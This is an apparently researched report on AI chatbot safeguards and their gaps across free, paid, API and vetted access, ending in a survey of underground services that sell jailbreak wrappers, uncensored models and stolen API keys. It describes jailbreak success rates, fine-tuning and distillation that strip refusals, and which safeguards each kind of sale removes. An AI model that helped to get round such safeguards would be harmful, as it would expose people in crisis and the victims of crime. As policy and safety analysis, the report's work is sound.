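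Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its app now seems likely to get a new owner. Brinsa reports an opening bid of $10 million for assets that include the app, the models, and users' accounts and chats. The bid depends on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. Attorneys general from 41 states, including Kentucky, and the District of Columbia have objected to the terms, and the judge has ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman.

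Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing public safety and consumer protection rules. Kentucky can therefore probably continue its case, though it would have to collect any penalty from the company through the bankruptcy court. The company's filing would not normally protect the founders.

If a buyer can acquire those conversations, users of other chatbots will have one more reason to keep quiet about suicidal thoughts.

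### Why delay saves lives

Restricting access to lethal means has some of the strongest evidence of any approach to suicide prevention, and the WHO recommends it to governments. Sri Lanka, for example, restricted the most lethal means then in common use, and its suicide rate roughly halved between 1995 and 2005. A 2007 analysis by David Gunnell and colleagues found that changes in unemployment, divorce and the civil war did not appear to explain the decline. If everyone had switched to an equally lethal means, the rate would hardly have changed.

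Restrictions work partly because the most dangerous period is often brief. In a study published in 2009, Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people who had attempted suicide. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide in that episode and attempting it. The figure is uncertain because the study could not include people who had died, some of whom may have planned for much longer, and because people remember a crisis imperfectly. Many of those interviewed had also been unhappy for a long time beforehand, so the short crisis doesn't mean their problems were minor.

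Delaying a suicide attempt can prevent a death, because most people do not go on to die by suicide later. Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped from attempting suicide, and reported in 1978 that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, often decades later. David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves and found in 2002 that only around one in 15 had died by suicide after nine years or more. The risk is still far above average, which is why follow-up care is important.

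### Does withholding information work in the same way?

Research on restricting access to physical means of suicide only indirectly supports withholding information about methods. Replacing an object removed from the home takes time, but a person whose chatbot refuses a question can open a search engine within seconds, so the delay may be too short to matter. Nobody appears to have measured whether chatbot refusals prevent suicide attempts.

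A 2020 review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies of what happened after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by 13% on average in the following weeks. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. This suggests that such a detail can influence people even when they could have found it elsewhere, perhaps because it reaches them at a bad moment. But someone asking a chatbot is already looking for the information, unlike the millions who come across it in the news. The studies are also observational, so other features of the coverage may explain part of the increase.

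One way a chatbot could be worse than a search engine is by answering follow-up questions. Search engines usually place a helpline above the results and leave the reader to make sense of the pages below. Doubt and inconvenience cause delay, so a chatbot that removes them may remove some of the protection that delay provides.

Withholding this information also does little harm, because most people with a legitimate question about suicide don't need it. Toxicologists and emergency doctors sometimes do, but they have professional sources. Refusing is therefore justified even if the benefit is small, and the evidence does not show that it is large.

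The research on delay gives even stronger support to what a chatbot does after refusing. If it keeps the person talking through the worst few minutes, it gains time, even if the information is available elsewhere. It can also do what clinicians often do and ask the person to put distance between themselves and anything they might use, for example by giving it to a relative for safekeeping. This request directly applies the evidence on physical means, but many refusals omit it, and a model that avoids every mention of means cannot make it.

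### Do chatbots also help people in distress?

Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen to use Replika and there was no comparison group, so the survey cannot show how many would have recovered anyway. The lawsuits are also a selective sample, since they include only people for whom things went badly.

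Better evidence comes from a randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among 210 adults, symptoms of depression and anxiety fell substantially more in those with access to Therabot than in those on a waiting list. The trial did not test whether the chatbot prevents suicide. The researchers had trained Therabot on conversations written for treatment, and they monitored its messages so they could step in. ChatGPT has neither the same training nor the same supervision, so the trial is much better evidence that a chatbot can help people in distress than that the popular ones do.

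Many people use popular chatbots for mental health support. A 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. More than nine in ten of those said it had helped. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because a person can feel helped by bad advice, particularly from a model that tends to agree with them. Still, the responses suggest that many young people would lose something they value if chatbots stopped discussing distress.

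A chatbot's effect on users depends as much on where they would otherwise turn as on the quality of its answers. An hour with ChatGPT may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have called a friend or a helpline. But a chatbot that listens, withholds methods and suggests a helpline could help someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, even if it misses some of the signs a trained counsellor would notice. The outside tests cannot distinguish these users, because simulated teenagers have no friends to call and cannot show whether a conversation would make a real person feel better.

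Providers could learn more from real conversations about self-harm. Where clinicians disagree about which of two safe replies is better, a company could assign the replies to users at random and, with their consent, ask them a day later how they are doing and whether they have contacted anyone. ChatGPT has enough of these conversations each week for such a study to detect even modest differences.

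## Are safeguards weaker for paying customers?

Chatbot providers rarely weaken safeguards just because a customer pays. ChatGPT and Claude subscribers agree to the same usage rules as free users, though they may get a different model. Developers who pay for the API work without some of the protections in the consumer products. OpenAI and Anthropic also relax certain safeguards for customers they have vetted.

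### What a subscription changes

A subscription mainly buys a better model and more use of it. In October 2025, free ChatGPT users could send 10 messages every five hours before the system moved them from GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, according to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). Plus subscribers could send 160 every three hours, about 27 times as many per hour. Anthropic initially planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

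A larger usage allowance gives a persistent user more chances to get past a refusal. A better model could also give more dangerous help if its safeguards failed, though providers tend to put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models.

Providers also know more about paying customers. A subscriber normally gives a card number and a billing name, while a free account may need only an email address, and people can use ChatGPT without logging in. In its response to GAO's tests, Grok's maker implied that it moderates some paying customers less strictly because it considers them a lower risk. OpenAI similarly uses stricter classifier settings for people who haven't logged in.

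A card makes a customer easier to trace, and a subscriber who misbehaves can lose an account they have paid for. But the card may be stolen, and a company can know a customer's real name without knowing their intent. GAO's testers got an attack plan from Grok even though its maker considered their type of account lower risk. The case for treating paying customers as lower risk is even weaker for suicide, because being able to afford a subscription does not make someone less likely to be in crisis.

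### Do free users get models that refuse less reliably?

In 2025, NBC News tried one jailbreak on several OpenAI models, asking about weapons and other serious harms. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, but the jailbreak worked on GPT-5-mini 49% of the time. Twenty tests is a small sample, and a model that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing in all of them. Even a 14% failure rate would be far below GPT-5-mini's 49%.

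Free users reached the weaker model sooner because their message allowance was much smaller, but Plus subscribers could also reach it after 160 messages. ChatGPT still offered an older model, o4-mini, which failed to refuse 93% of the time. Older models were then available mainly to subscribers, so a paying user could end up with a model that refused even less reliably than the free fallback.

The difference between the models partly reflected how capable OpenAI thought they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card says that all the models in that family received the same kind of safety training. OpenAI added further biological and chemical safeguards to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, as a precaution in case it could help a novice cause severe harm.

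Matching safeguards to capability is reasonable for weapons, because a weaker model that agrees to help may not help much. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 answers about biological weapons from another OpenAI model that NBC News had jailbroken. Many of the steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and probably would not have worked together. The same policy protects less against self-harm, because a small model can repeat a dangerous fact as accurately as a large one. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University tested free and paid ChatGPT accounts and other chatbots on self-harm, and reported that the safeguards could fail across the range of products.

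OpenAI has since released newer models, and it scans every conversation with GPT-6 Astra for dangerous biology and chemistry. This scanning is little evidence of how reliably a smaller model would refuse, which matters if free users might reach one after hitting a limit. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when someone is in distress, ChatGPT switches to a more suitable model one message at a time, then returns to the default model (quoted in Willison, 2025). He mentioned no difference between free and paid plans.

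Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on current free and paid accounts. The four teenage accounts in *Safety Not Found* were all free, and GAO ran only one test on each chatbot, so neither study can show what difference payment makes.

Fable 5's classifiers can also move paying customers to a weaker model, but they do so because a request looks dangerous. In 2025, ChatGPT switched customers when they had used up an allowance, regardless of what they asked next.

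### What the API leaves out

The model's trained refusals and the provider's monitoring still apply when a developer uses the API, but the safeguards built into the website or app don't. Anthropic's usage policy covers both the developer and the people who use the developer's product, so someone using a small companion app is no more allowed to seek a suicide method than someone on the Claude website.

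Protections for people in distress are less complete. Anthropic describes its automated detection of suicide and self-harm risk as part of its own consumer application. The system scans for signs that the user is in distress, requests for advice about someone else, and fiction with major suicide themes. A developer who wants the same detection and helpline banner presumably has to build them.

The website's system prompt is also missing, and Fable 5.1 failed far more often without it in Anthropic's tests. A careful developer can write a prompt that recovers much of that protection, but others may write one that covers only the product's personality.

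Anthropic also requires a consumer chatbot to tell users that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. If the product assesses, diagnoses or treats a mental health condition, a qualified person has to review each recommendation before it reaches the individual, who must also know that AI was involved. This would rule out a fully automated therapist built on Claude. General information about how a condition or treatment works is exempt, as is education about stress and sleep, so a wellness app can avoid the review requirement if it keeps to these topics, though the boundary is rather blurry.

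Children are a particular concern because Anthropic's own consumer services are only for adults, so minors who are allowed to use Claude all reach it through a developer's product. Developers can offer products to minors if they follow additional rules. Anthropic says in its *Child safety guidance for developers* that it trains its models to refuse requests that endanger minors and monitors for abuse across its services. It leaves product-specific risks to the developer, who decides what the product does and who can use it.

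Other measures are only suggestions. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends that developers keep an identifier for each request and consider giving one to each user. A developer who does neither might notice repeated questions about poisons but be unable to tell who asked them.

### Custom training

Some providers also let customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples, usually to teach it a company's style or a specialized task. Models learn to refuse through training, so further training can undo those refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that custom training costing less than a dollar could remove most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found that harmless training data could weaken refusals somewhat, so a developer may weaken this safeguard by accident.

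OpenAI has responded by screening customers' training data for harmful material. It later also began testing the finished models and blocking those that gave too many unsafe answers. Screening is unlikely to prevent accidental damage to safeguards, because there is no harmful material for it to find, but testing the finished model can detect the damage. The provider can also keep using its separate classifiers, since a customized model still runs on the provider's computers.

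A customer could instead use a chatbot's answers to train a different model, a practice called *distillation*. This can copy much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Anthropic forbids customers to do this without permission, and at launch Fable 5's classifiers sent requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model. The company was mainly worried about large-scale copying by competitors, but anyone could use the resulting models if their makers released them openly.

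### What vetted customers can unlock

OpenAI and Anthropic openly weaken safeguards for some customers only through vetted access. These customers usually pay, but paying does not unlock the additional help. Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI tells security customers that a purchase or contract does not by itself guarantee access to its specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

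The current restricted model, Mythos 5.2, shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most of the test's tasks evidently did not trigger the safeguards. The difference could be much larger for a toxicologist or virologist.

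Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI has a similar security program, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for life scientists to get access.

| Program | Who can apply | What the provider checks | What approval unlocks |
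|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, and the applicant's security work | Malware analysis and confirmation of software flaws |
| Claude, Red Team Access | Organizations | The same, plus evidence of professional testing and stricter security controls | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
| Claude, Specialized Access | Organizations | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
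| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organizations | Identity, intended use and risk | Defensive work, with separate approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission | Approved biology research, such as vaccine development |

The checks get much stricter as the work gets more dangerous. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with relevant certifications, and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic also requires background checks. Approval covers up to 75 people, or 25 at the Specialized level.

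OpenAI's biology program puts much of the responsibility on the institution. It must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

Biology programs are the closest thing to vetted access for chemistry. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says offers a "refined set of safeguards" that is more permissive for biology. A drug company might therefore get help with molecular design that an ordinary subscriber could not.

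Approval in one field does not carry over to another. A security tester with access to Mythos still faces the usual biology safeguards, and none of the programs in the table relaxes safeguards on suicide. Anthropic's bans on developing chemical weapons, producing illegal drugs and seeking suicide methods apply at every level. The security program also forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still bans stealing data and deploying malware.

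However, approval removes some of the software that would otherwise enforce these rules. A vetted biologist who asked for help with a weapon would still be breaking the policy, but there might be one fewer classifier to block the answer. The remaining protection would come from the model's training, any classifiers still running, and later review of the conversation. Anthropic therefore requires data retention by default, with exemptions for some organizations. It also reserves the right to agree on different rules with certain government customers.

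### Is checking identity worth the cost?

The case for identity checks is that they let a provider help legitimate specialists without giving the same help to everybody. They may also deter misuse. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that people behave differently when they believe somebody knows who they are, and that verified access only has to remove the assumption of anonymity to have this effect. Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI products for safety, so he has a professional interest in stricter controls. His argument is still plausible, because someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to avoid showing the provider a passport.

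Identity checks work badly for conversations about suicide, where deterring someone from confiding in a chatbot is itself a harm. This is a good reason to require them only for requests that need specialist access.

Anthropic began asking some consumer accounts for identification in April 2026, and its policy covers Free accounts as well as paid Pro and Max accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The check requires a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them or use them to train its models.

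TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. Storing the images with Persona keeps them off Anthropic's systems, but it also gives another company a collection of passports and faces that would attract thieves, and a face is much harder to replace than a leaked password.

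A provider that needs to know only one thing about a user can use a less intrusive check. For age checks on Claude, the company Yoti can estimate a person's age from a selfie. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti then deletes the image and passes on only whether the person is old enough. A similar system could in principle confirm that someone is a licensed pharmacist without revealing their name to the provider. It would be less useful for investigating misuse, because the provider would need a way to recover the name.

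The greater harm to science may be the exclusion of legitimate researchers. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs or temporary paper documents, which will shut out some people who are who they say they are. OpenAI's biology program accepts only organizations, so independent researchers cannot apply on their own. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, another route to less restricted services, is open only to select institutions, though the company acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered a plan for laboratories led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, but it still limited even verified biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models and did not give them its stronger model.

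Governments may also want providers to exclude people. If Anthropic had had its customers' passports on file in June, it might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans and cut off only foreigners. That would have been less disruptive but also made such an order easier to impose.

Fraud limits what any of these checks can achieve, and there seem to be no public statistics on how often people cheat them. Requiring a physical document and a live selfie makes it harder to use a photograph of someone else's passport, but neither this nor a check on an organization's credentials can detect a real person who is lying about their purpose. Aum Shinrikyo bought materials through front companies, so its paperwork might have made it look like a legitimate customer.

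An honest customer can also lose control of an account after passing every check. Both companies ban the resale of vetted access, and Anthropic requires approved organizations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. A stolen key therefore works for at most a week. Anthropic will stop accepting these keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026.

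## Who sells chatbots without safeguards, and what do buyers get?

People who cannot pass a provider's identity checks, or would rather not try, can look for a third party that asks only for payment. Security companies and a few academics have studied these sellers since 2023, mostly by reading cybercrime forums and sometimes by buying what they found there. Many sellers claim to have built their own powerful AI, but most of these rent or copy a model somebody else built, and some have no product at all.

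### Three kinds of seller

Many sellers run a *wrapper*, a website or messaging bot that passes each customer's request to a mainstream model through the API and returns the answer. The seller adds a jailbreak to each request. If it works, the model answers requests it was trained to refuse, and the customer doesn't get the protections built into the provider's own website. But the request still goes through the provider's computers, so the provider may block the answer or close the seller's account.

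Other sellers run an uncensored model on computers they own or rent. Their claim to have removed every safeguard is easier to believe because no AI company handles the requests. Only the seller could add a classifier or ban a customer, and has little reason to do either. But these services can use only open-weight models, which are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones.

Resellers offer access to ordinary accounts with mainstream providers. Some share accounts among several customers, and others sell stolen logins or API keys, the codes that let software use an account and charge its owner. Resale alone doesn't remove the model's safeguards, but it hides the user's identity from the provider. If the provider bans the account, the buyer can get another. ChatGPT would send any self-harm alert to a contact chosen by someone other than the buyer.

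| Seller | What the seller claims to remove | What can still stop a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around a mainstream model | The model's refusals | The provider's classifiers, its monitoring, and a ban on the seller's account |
| Service running an uncensored model | Every safeguard | Any refusals left in the model, and any limits the seller adds |
| Reseller of accounts or API keys | Usually nothing, though the buyer avoids identity checks | The model's refusals and the provider's classifiers and monitoring |

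These categories overlap. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview from a security company, describes both services that combine several existing models and packs of jailbreak prompts for buyers to use themselves. Many sellers deliver their product through the messaging app Telegram.

### The 14 services on sale in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of this market, now has mainly historical value. It collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Searching them for 145 terms related to language models left 25 relevant listings, which advertised 14 services.

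The study's better-known total of 212 malicious services includes 198 free chatbots that members of the public had set up on two ordinary hosting platforms. The researchers found these by searching for words from the paid listings, then sent them test prompts. A chatbot counted as malicious if it produced at least one usable piece of harmful code, phishing email or scam web page. The total therefore reflects how many such chatbots the researchers could find, and only about 7% of them were for sale.

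The researchers had difficulty buying the 14 services. They received two free samples and bought seven more, but three other sellers took their money and sent nothing. Another seller became suspicious when they asked how well the product worked, and turned them away.

Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of the nine services they obtained. Six used OpenAI models and one used an open-weight model. Three of the six ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. The other three used older OpenAI models that the researchers classed as uncensored, so their sellers needed no jailbreak. Those three services stopped working when OpenAI retired the older models in January 2024. By March, four of the nine services were still available.

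Prices ranged from about $5 to $199 a month, with no clear link to quality. A $10 service wrote malicious code that would compile (pass the basic check needed before a program can run) in 57% of tests, compared with 22% for a service that cost $120 a month. The $10 service also wrote readable phishing emails far more often.

Even the better services were limited. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two specific software flaws and received 50, none of which worked. They also showed phishing emails to 83 people, who correctly identified 78% of those from the services and 69% of those from other sources. Today's models write much better code and prose, so these results are weak evidence of what a working service could produce now.

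The study also shows that a seller's income is poor evidence of a working product. The researchers found from public cryptocurrency records that one service had received more than $28,000 in under two months. That service was one of the three that took the researchers' payment and sent nothing.

The sample leaves out sellers who advertised only in private channels or used words the researchers had not searched for. Lin and colleagues also chose markets for malicious code and similar products and deliberately left out those for illegal drugs, where anyone selling a chatbot to drug producers might well have advertised. Six of the 14 sellers claimed that their product could do anything, but the demonstrations in their listings covered only cybercrime.

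### Uncensored models and the websites that use them

By 2025, a seller could choose from thousands of uncensored models. To count them, Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models that others had labelled uncensored and the same number whose makers described safety training. They then trained a program to classify other models by their descriptions and origins. A model is probably uncensored if it was built from an uncensored model or trained on conversations with the refusals removed. The program classified about 99% of the labelled models correctly.

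The count of 11,598 overstates the variety on offer, because about three quarters of these models are compressed copies that take less computing power to run. But it excludes models with misleading descriptions and those that appear only on other websites.

Uncensored models still refused some harmful prompts. The researchers gave 55 such prompts to 84 uncensored models sampled from their list and to 22 safety-trained models. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts, and the safety-trained models answered 23%. The real gap in willingness may be larger, because the researchers identified refusals by stock phrases and would have counted an apology followed by an answer as a refusal. They did not check whether the instructions would work.

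The same researchers looked for websites that used these models. They collected 853 applications advertised as uncensored from seven online directories and narrowed them to 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They could identify the underlying models for only 65, of which 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. The true number is probably higher, since they could not tell which models the other 123 used. Their search would also have missed most services that operate only on Telegram or underground forums.

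Sexual role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 of the 52 websites. Fifteen offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual stories. Some websites offered more than one of these. If customers are divided among the services in roughly the same proportions as the websites, most people who pay for an uncensored model want erotica. About 71% of the websites charged by subscription or by credits for each message.

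More expensive plans did not always have fewer restrictions. One role-play website had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Its higher-priced plans added more capable models, including GPT-4, which is trained to refuse some requests.

### What sellers offer in 2026

The market has grown since the two academic studies, but its basic structure has changed little. According to a July 2026 report from the security company ThreatDown, *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, most "criminal AI" is a jailbreak wrapper, marked-up access to a legitimate API, or a fake product whose seller takes the money and disappears. Models that criminals trained from scratch are extremely rare. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* similarly found that in late 2025 the market was consolidating around jailbreak services rather than independent models.

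ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines one wrapper. The service has a free tier and four paid ones, from $12.99 to $99 a month, and accepts cryptocurrency without checking the buyer's identity. On a cybercrime network, the seller denied that it was a jailbroken version of another company's product. ThreatDown inspected the code the website sends to every visitor's browser and found Grok 3 models listed as the main engine for all chats. When its researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it replied that it was Grok 4.

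SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) gives this finding extra weight because the code and the chatbot's answers both pointed to the same company, though they differed on the version. ThreatDown treats the chatbot's answers as suggestive because an operator can program them, so the code is the stronger evidence. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but it doesn't show how the seller got access, and the chatbot did not confirm it.

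If the code is accurate, the service was not a very good deal. xAI had released Grok 4 a year earlier, so customers were mainly getting an older model. The cheapest paid tier allowed about 200 messages a month, not many more than a ChatGPT Plus subscriber could send in three hours in late 2025. The seller advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Either most customers barely used the service or the seller made up the figures. Reselling Grok's answers also breaks xAI's rules, as SiliconANGLE pointed out.

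In August 2026, the security company Sophos found a different kind of service, whose seller claimed to have built its own large model (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Sophos thought it was more likely a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but had low confidence in this. When its researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple piece of malware, the chatbot supplied the code without objection. They did not run the code, so the test supports the seller's claim about refusals but not its claim about quality. The seller charged $35 to $75 a month on the forum and about $22 to $47 on its own website, with no explanation for the difference.

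Sophos expects services like this to last longer than wrappers because a mainstream provider can fix the weakness that a jailbreak exploits. That is reasonable, and the three services that failed when OpenAI retired its old models show the risk of depending on a provider. But Trend Micro describes the surviving jailbreak sellers as durable. The 2023 sample doesn't settle the question, because one of its four survivors was the only service with an open-weight model and the other three relied on jailbreak prompts.

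The resale of chatbot access gets less attention. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one forum member selling API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another advertising cheap access to several models at once. Both sellers were new to the forums, but other members quickly endorsed them. The endorsements may be genuine, or the sellers' friends may have written them.

Rapid7 considers stolen accounts an overlooked part of the market. A buyer with a stolen key can use a powerful model at the victim's expense and avoid restrictions tied to the buyer's own identity. A stolen account can also expose the victim's private conversations and uploaded files. Rapid7 found that offenders at the cheap end of the market often use free tools or stolen access rather than subscribe to a specialized service.

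### How far can buyers and readers trust the claims?

Buyers have little protection against fraud. Someone who paid for a chatbot to help with a crime is unlikely to complain to the police, and forum reviews may be fake. Rapid7 warns that many small services are short-lived rebrandings of public models, and compares some to a "scam-of-the-month". Sellers also reuse famous names. The creator of one of the best-known tools shut it down in August 2023, but unrelated sellers still use its name for products that share none of its code.

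Prices are no more reliable a guide than they were in 2023. Rapid7 found entry-level subscriptions for a few dozen dollars and systems marketed to professionals for thousands, but it warns that prices change rapidly. CyberScoop reports that one seller offered lifetime access for as little as $220. Such access may not last long, since five of the nine services in the 2023 sample had disappeared by the following March.

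Readers need some caution with this research too, because most of it comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and benefit if customers fear a sophisticated criminal AI industry. ThreatDown, for example, tells organizations in its report that they have six months to prepare, then recommends the kind of monitoring it sells. The companies' finding that most products are rented, copied or fake is more convincing than their predictions, because it makes the criminal industry look less impressive. The academic studies also support this finding.

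### Why pay when uncensored models are free?

Free alternatives have multiplied. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published at the end of May 2026, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that developers had altered with one recent method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Applying the method used to require an expert, but free software can now do it in as little as a few minutes.

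In July, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models under five labels that suggest missing safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads don't measure the number of people using these models, because one person can download many models and automated systems can download the same one repeatedly.

ThreatDown compares these models with a service that costs $50 a week and concludes that a criminal has an easy choice. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 can run an altered model. A subscriber to the service would spend that much in eight weeks. Some people still pay, but there seems to be no representative survey of their reasons.

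Buyers probably pay mainly for convenience. A subscriber can start typing immediately, while someone using a free model has to choose one, install it and work out why it is slow. Sophos saw forum members asking one another for help with basic setup, so setup is an obstacle for some offenders. Unit 42 security researchers quoted by CyberScoop contrast an easy-to-use paid service with free jailbreaks that often fail. But the advantage may not last. When Lin and colleagues examined 32 forum listings about uncensored models in 2025, more than a third came from people explaining how to build a free replacement for the paid services.

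Some paid services can give buyers a more capable model than they could run themselves. A wrapper can offer a closed model, which nobody can download. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review commissioned by the British government and cited by NPR, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. However, the best open-weight models are far too large for a $400 laptop, so someone who wants one without safeguards may have to rent expensive computers or pay a seller who has already done so.

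Buyers cannot count on getting the better model. The Grok wrapper apparently relied on an old one, and even when a wrapper's jailbreak works, the provider's classifiers may still block the most dangerous answers. According to the security company ReliaQuest, offenders weigh capability against reliability, cost and control when choosing a model, and now use specialized "dark" chatbots less often. They can also switch models quickly. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, watched one offender abandon a model with safeguards for an uncensored version, which completed the task.

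The free option is more private, because a model on someone's own computer can work without the internet, so no company sees the questions. A wrapper sends them to at least the seller and the provider. If the seller promises not to keep records, the customer cannot check, and a criminal seller could use embarrassing or incriminating questions for blackmail. Cryptocurrency hides the customer's name but not the payment, which is how Lin and colleagues could add up one seller's income. A resold account may be even less private than a wrapper, since its owner or another buyer might be able to read the chat history.

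Someone who can install a free model therefore has little to gain from paying for access, unless they need a more capable model than their computer can run. The most likely customers are people who lack the skill or patience to install one, and people who believe the advertising.

### What do people use these services for?

Most of the documented uses are fraud, hacking and sexual content. Rapid7 describes criminals using AI to write phishing messages, translate conversations with victims, fix malicious code, forge documents and sort stolen data. The wrapper that ThreatDown examined charged extra for compiling a file on a person, and its most expensive tier included assistants for tracing money, exploiting software, analyzing documents and creating false identities. None of the four dealt with chemistry.

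Researchers often have to infer use from what sellers advertise or what offenders say. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied more than 160 conversations about AI, collected from cybercrime forums over seven months, and found growing curiosity about the technology. Such conversations do not show that anyone acted on that interest.

None of these studies documents anyone buying access to ask about suicide, drug production or chemical weapons. The nearest evidence on weapons concerns explosives. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found the claim, but NPR does not say whether the person paid for the AI or whether its answer was accurate. The security company Resecurity (2025) says a darknet chatbot serves both criminals and terrorists,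 but this does not establish that any of them asked about chemical weapons.

There is evidence that uncensored models answer questions about drugs and physical harm, but not that people pay for those answers. In the test by Lin and colleagues, uncensored models answered 77% of prompts about illegal activity and 68% of those about physical harm without a refusal, compared with 24% and 22% for safety-trained models. Both categories are broad, and the researchers downloaded these models rather than buying access to a service.

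The evidence on self-harm is even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 237 uncensored models, about 2% of their total, whose descriptions included terms related to self-harm or mental health. These can include both dark role-play and models meant for emotional support, and the count does not show who used them. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism center in Nebraska, told NPR that he worries less about the information these models give than about their enthusiasm for harmful plans. He was talking about violence, but a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal person in the same way would be dangerous even if it gave no information about methods.

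The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such purchases are rare. Researchers have looked mainly where cybercriminals trade and mostly asked the chatbots for malicious code and phishing emails. A person in crisis has little reason to visit a hacking forum and is more likely to find a general uncensored chat service advertised in an ordinary AI directory.

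## How does jailbreak-for-pay change the risk of each harm?

Nobody has documented a person buying access to ask about suicide, drug production or chemical weapons, so any estimate of the added risk has to start from which safeguards a sale removes. The table below treats each type of access separately because the safeguards removed vary by seller. For example, someone who logs in to a resold ChatGPT account still uses OpenAI's own app, while someone who buys resold API access does not. "Inferred" marks entries that follow from how the products work but that no published test seems to have checked.

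### Which safeguards survive a sale?

| Safeguard | Resold login | Resold API access | Wrapper with a jailbreak | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive (inferred) | Survive if the seller supplies the real model | Fail when the jailbreak works | Mostly gone |
| Provider's classifiers | Survive (inferred) | Survive for requests that reach the provider | Survive, but some jailbreaks get past them | Gone |
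| Account monitoring | Points to the wrong person (inferred) | Sees the seller, not the buyer | Sees the seller, not the buyer (inferred) | Gone |
| Crisis response | Survives, but alerts go to the wrong contact (inferred) | Supportive replies survive, the banner does not (inferred) | Replies uncertain, no banner (inferred) | Little or nothing left (inferred) |
| Age checks | Unreliable on a shared account (inferred) | Gone unless the seller adds them (inferred) | Gone unless the seller adds them (inferred) | Gone unless the seller adds them (inferred) |
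| Parental alerts | Gone (inferred) | Gone (inferred) | Gone (inferred) | Gone (inferred) |

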